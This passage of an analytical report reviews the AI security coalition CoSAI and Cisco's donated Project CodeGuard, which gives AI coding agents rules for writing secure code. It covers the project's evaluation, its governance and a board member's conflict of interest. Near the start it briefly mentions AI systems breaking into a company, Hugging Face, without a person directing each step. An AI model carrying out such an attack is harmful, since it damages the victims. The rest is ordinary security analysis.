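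The forecast about code was right in direction, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. It is harder to establish whether that share had reached 80% by the end of 2025, because labs count AI-written code in different ways.

The forecast about the teenager runs until March 2027, so it could still come true. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI systems can attack a real company without a person directing each step. But OpenAI's models were running inside a major lab with far more than $100 of computing power, and a developer can restrict what its public models will do. The board members were probably right that AI would make weaker attackers more capable, but too confident about how much and how soon.

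The virtual collaborators have partly arrived. Agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and CoSAI's March 2026 report described companies already using groups of them. It is less clear that many companies have anything like the security analyst the board members imagined, one that joins the team, learns its habits over months and needs performance reviews.

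Changes to CoSAI's board are slight evidence against the forecast about the security market. Several established vendors have left, as they might if their business were in trouble, but new companies that sell protection for AI agents have joined. Customers may be changing what they buy more than they are leaving the market.

The update also proposed seven priorities, and CoSAI has acted on most of them. It has published on agent identity and on limiting agents' access, and has set up groups on monitoring and on the security of AI-written code. Project CodeGuard, which Cisco donated later, also addresses the security of AI-written code. A fifth priority, building links between AI researchers and security specialists, is too vague to check. The remaining two were guidelines for security teams made up of people and AI systems, and norms on how much developers should disclose about their models'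 capabilities. CoSAI's 2026 review lists no paper on either.

The board members' most contentious claim, made in passing, was that the solution was not to slow down AI development ("that ship has sailed"). They offered little argument for this beyond saying that economic pressure made AI agents inevitable. Economic pressure does make a slowdown difficult, but governments restrict profitable technologies fairly often, and the board members didn't discuss why AI should be different. They also didn't need the claim, because their recommendation to design systems on the assumption that failures will happen, contain the damage and recover quickly is good advice at any pace of development.

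## Cisco's donation of Project CodeGuard

Cisco released Project CodeGuard, its security rules for AI coding agents, as open source on 16 October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco unveils Project CodeGuard, an open-source framework to secure AI-written software* (2025). Cisco donated the project to CoSAI on 9 February 2026. Santos's work is easier to see in CodeGuard than elsewhere in CoSAI because GitHub publicly records who changes the project and who reviews the changes.

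### How it works

A coding agent, which writes and edits software for a developer, can produce a program that works but is easy to attack. For example, when asked for a function that looks up a user in a database, the agent may paste the username straight into the query. An attacker can then enter query code instead of a name, and the database will run it. The safe version sends the name separately, as data. Other common faults include passwords written into the code, weak cryptography and missing checks on what a user is allowed to do, according to OASIS Open's *Cisco Donates Project CodeGuard to Coalition for Secure AI* (2026).

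Many coding tools read a file of standing instructions from the project's folder, so developers could use it to warn the agent about these faults. But *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites research showing that such files mostly cover what the software should do and seldom mention security. A ready-made set of security rules fills that gap.

CodeGuard's guidance comes in two forms, rules and skills. A rule is a plain text file that the coding tool adds to the model's instructions. Some rules are always active, such as the ban on hardcoded credentials (passwords and keys written directly into the code). Others load only when the agent works on certain types of file. A skill is a package of guidance that the agent opens for relevant tasks, such as writing login code.

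Skills save space in the model's working context. One way of installing CodeGuard without skills loads all 23 core rules into every session, according to Project CodeGuard's *Getting Started*. However, an agent using skills might not recognise that a task involves security, and would then never open the guidance.

Coding tools also read instructions from different folders and in different formats. CodeGuard's developers keep one master copy of each rule, and scripts called translators convert it for Cursor, GitHub Copilot and other tools. Early releases put the version for OpenAI's Codex in a folder that Codex didn't search, so Codex didn't load the guidance and gave no warning.

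### One rule in use

Cisco's *No Hardcoded Credentials* is one of the always-active rules. A developer might paste in a secret key from the payment company Stripe and ask the agent to write code that charges a customer's card. Without the rule, the agent might copy the key into the program, and anyone who later saw the code could use it.

The rule requires the agent to treat all code as public and lists signs of a secret, such as the "sk_live_" prefix on Stripe's live secret keys or a variable name containing "password". The agent should recognise the secret, write the program to fetch it from secure storage outside the code, and explain how it applied the rule. It can also use the list to find secrets when it reviews existing code.

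The agent may not follow a rule, because the rule is only text and models sometimes ignore their instructions. Cisco acknowledged this when it released the project, warning that the rules "do not guarantee that any given output is secure" and that developers should keep reviewing their code. An ordinary program is more dependable for faults with a recognisable pattern. Anthropic's security plugin for its coding agent, Claude Code, scans each edited file for risky patterns without using a model. CodeGuard's rules can also cover faults that take some judgement to identify, and they work with many companies' tools.

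### Cisco's evaluation

The main evidence that the rules help comes from Cisco. *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?*, by a Cisco employee posting as thomas-bartlett, described three experiments with 2,717 coding prompts. The employee gave every prompt to two agents built on GPT-5. One had no tools, while the other could look up 22 CodeGuard rules and was instructed to check for relevant guidelines before writing.

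The two agents produced 5,434 pieces of code, which Cisco scanned with Semgrep and, where suitable, CodeQL. Both programs search code for known insecure patterns without running it. They reported 415 findings for the agent without the rules (about 15.3 per 100 prompts) and 264 for the agent with them (about 9.7 per 100), a reduction of 36%.

| Prompts | Number | Findings without rules | Findings with rules | Per 100 prompts |
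|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's own | 680 | 107 | 65 | 15.7 → 9.6 |
| SecurityEval | 121 | 66 | 27 | 54.5 → 22.3 |
| CyberSecEval | 1,916 | 242 | 172 | 12.6 → 9.0 |

Cisco wrote the first set of prompts to match its rules, so the other two sets are better tests. SecurityEval comes from researchers at the University of Notre Dame and CyberSecEval from Meta. The rules reduced findings on both, and the largest of the three reductions was on SecurityEval, so Cisco's choice of prompts doesn't explain the result.

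The effect looks smaller when measured by the share of code with no scanner findings, which rose from about 90% to 93% across the three sets.

That standard is not very demanding. *SPLASH* (2026) explains that scanners are good at spotting dangerous lines but often miss flaws caused by missing code. If a program never checks whether a user may open a file, a scanner may have no suspicious pattern to find. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) reports that when SecurityEval's creators examined code written by GitHub Copilot, CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples, while people reading the code found it in 73.84%.

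No security expert reviewed the code in Cisco's study, so the true number of flaws was probably well above 264. The study may understate CodeGuard's benefit if the rules led the agent to add missing checks that the scanners couldn't detect, or overstate it if the rules mainly removed flaws that scanners can detect. The results don't show which happened.

More seriously, Cisco reported no test of whether the code still worked. A program can pass a security scan by leaving out the risky thing it was supposed to do. Cisco's showcase example used a prompt for code to decode some data and turn it back into a usable object. The first agent used pickle, a Python format that can run an attacker's commands when a program opens it. The agent with the rules used JSON, a safer format. JSON is usually the better choice, but the code using it would fail if another program had saved the data with pickle.

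Other methods of making AI-written code secure have done badly when researchers tested whether the code was both secure and working. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) found that CodeQL rated 98.5% of the code from one method, PromSec, as secure, but only 15.5% was both secure and working. There is no sign that CodeGuard breaks code on anything like this scale, but some of the 36% could come from code that no longer works.

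The comparison has two further problems. Only one agent was told to stop and look for guidelines, and that pause might have improved its code whatever the guidelines contained. A third agent with guidelines on another subject would have helped to settle this. The agent that was given the rules also had to look them up, whereas a normal installation gives the model the always-active ones every time, so results in ordinary use could be better or worse.

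Cisco was testing its own tool, and thomas-bartlett also contributes to the project. The author did acknowledge that the study used a single model, mostly short pieces of code and no human review. The results make it likely that CodeGuard reduces common, easily detected faults in code from GPT-5, but they are much weaker evidence of how much safer a finished product would be.

### What the transfer was supposed to add

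CodeGuard was already open source when Cisco donated it in February 2026, so anyone could read, use and adapt it without the donation. Santos (2026) explained the donation in a post on CoSAI's website, repeating his argument from the launch that AI security needs collective effort. He said the benefits were faster innovation, neutrality, trust and wider adoption.

The donation was meant to speed up innovation by drawing contributions from experts in many industries. Cisco had invited outsiders to submit rules and translators from the start, but the transfer might make them more willing, since a company has less reason to hold back when a competitor doesn't own the project. In its post on the donation, Cisco predicted that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft would contribute.

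It is not obvious that the donation made CodeGuard more neutral. Santos named six coding agents that work with CodeGuard, and Cisco makes none of them, so it had little reason to favour one over another. Four of the six come from companies with seats on CoSAI's board: Google, Microsoft (through GitHub), OpenAI and Anthropic. But Cisco can no longer decide alone to change the terms for future versions or let the project lapse, which has some value for a company that plans to rely on the rules for years.

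Santos expected trust to come from open, community-driven governance. The rules were already public, but CoSAI brought OASIS's procedures for appeals and public records. CoSAI also requires a licence agreement from contributors, which reduces the risk of later disputes over the right to use their work. Part of the governance may predate the transfer, because a version of Project CodeGuard's *Contributing* that still directed maintainers to the old repository described a technical review of each change to the rules, followed by a community review about every two weeks.

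The case for wider adoption is the most straightforward, because CoSAI's members include both the makers of coding agents and large companies that use them. Interest has grown since the transfer. CodeGuard's repository had about 127 stars on GitHub in mid-April 2026, according to CoSAI's list of repositories, and about 208 in early June, nearly twice as many as any other CoSAI repository. But no comparable count exists from before the donation, so CodeGuard might have grown as quickly under Cisco.

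CoSAI has promoted the project less than these numbers would justify. CodeGuard was not among the six repositories that CoSAI featured on GitHub in July 2026. The coalition's second-year review that month didn't name it either, though CoSAI (2026) listed a special interest group on the security of AI-assisted coding.

### Santos on both sides

Santos worked for Cisco and co-chaired the board of CoSAI when Cisco donated CodeGuard to the coalition. Cisco stood to gain publicity and free improvements to a tool it uses internally, and its engineers' view of secure coding might become more widely shared. A co-chair from Cisco could help the company by steering the board towards accepting the project, or by praising it more than an outsider would.

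The second worry has some support. Santos's byline on the CoSAI post gave only his coalition title, and he wrote about Cisco in the third person. A reader who didn't know him would have had no sign that the co-chair welcoming the donation worked for the donor. He wrote that CodeGuard guides agents "to generate secure code from the first keystroke", but left out the warning in Cisco's October announcement that the rules guarantee nothing. He probably wrote that announcement too, since a reader's comment beneath it congratulates "Omar".

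OASIS handled this better in its press release, where Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security and trust officer, spoke for the company and LaBianca of Google spoke for CoSAI. But when they announced the donation, neither OASIS nor Santos explained how the board had agreed to accept it or whether Santos had taken part in the decision.

There are good reasons not to overstate the conflict. Cisco has one vote on a large board, and Google had made a similar donation five months earlier, when LaBianca was co-chair. When a coalition relies on its members to contribute their own work, some people will often represent both the donor and the recipient. The open licence also protects users, because anyone could copy CodeGuard and continue it separately if Cisco's engineers ran the project badly or slanted the rules towards the company's interests. Santos could still have avoided most of the problem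 by adding "Cisco" to his byline.

### Who has run the project since

Community governance, the other answer to the conflict of interest, depends on people outside Cisco taking part, and few appear in the early record. Project CodeGuard's *Releases* lists six changes in version 1.3.1, the first release after the one that moved the project to CoSAI. Santos made two, thomas-bartlett made two, and ramraaj25, a contributor whose employer is unclear, made the other two. The changes improved the packaging and documentation and added support for another coding agent, but left the rules unchanged.

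On the day of the donation, nik-kale (2026) proposed a new rule in *Add CWE Top 25 (2025) mapping and new resource limits rule (CWE-770)*, which compared CodeGuard with a standard list of 25 common software weaknesses. The existing rules fully covered 16 of the weaknesses and partly covered eight. They did not cover the failure to limit the use of resources, as when a website lets someone try passwords as fast as a computer can send them. The new rule addresses that weakness.

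Santos turned it down, asking the contributor to raise an issue first and explaining that work on the comparison was already under way. He also said that he had tried rules like this, and "the models will pick random values for rate limiting". A ban on hardcoded passwords applies to every program, but a sensible limit on requests depends on the application, and a model that guesses could lock out real customers or fail to stop an attacker. The contributor agreed to drop the rule.

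Even this exchange may have been between colleagues. The username suggests Nik Kale, who is a principal engineer at Cisco and contributes to CoSAI, according to Sessionize. If the user is Kale, Cisco employees made at least four of the six changes in version 1.3.1, and also proposed and rejected the new rule.

This record covers only the first few months, when one would expect the original developers to do most of the work. Cisco had also promised that its engineers would keep contributing. By May 2026 the project's guide supported more coding agents and used CoSAI's categories to explain who in a company should be responsible for installing and updating the rules, so CodeGuard was becoming part of the coalition's wider work. But CodeGuard had 23 core rules, the same number as when Cisco donated it.
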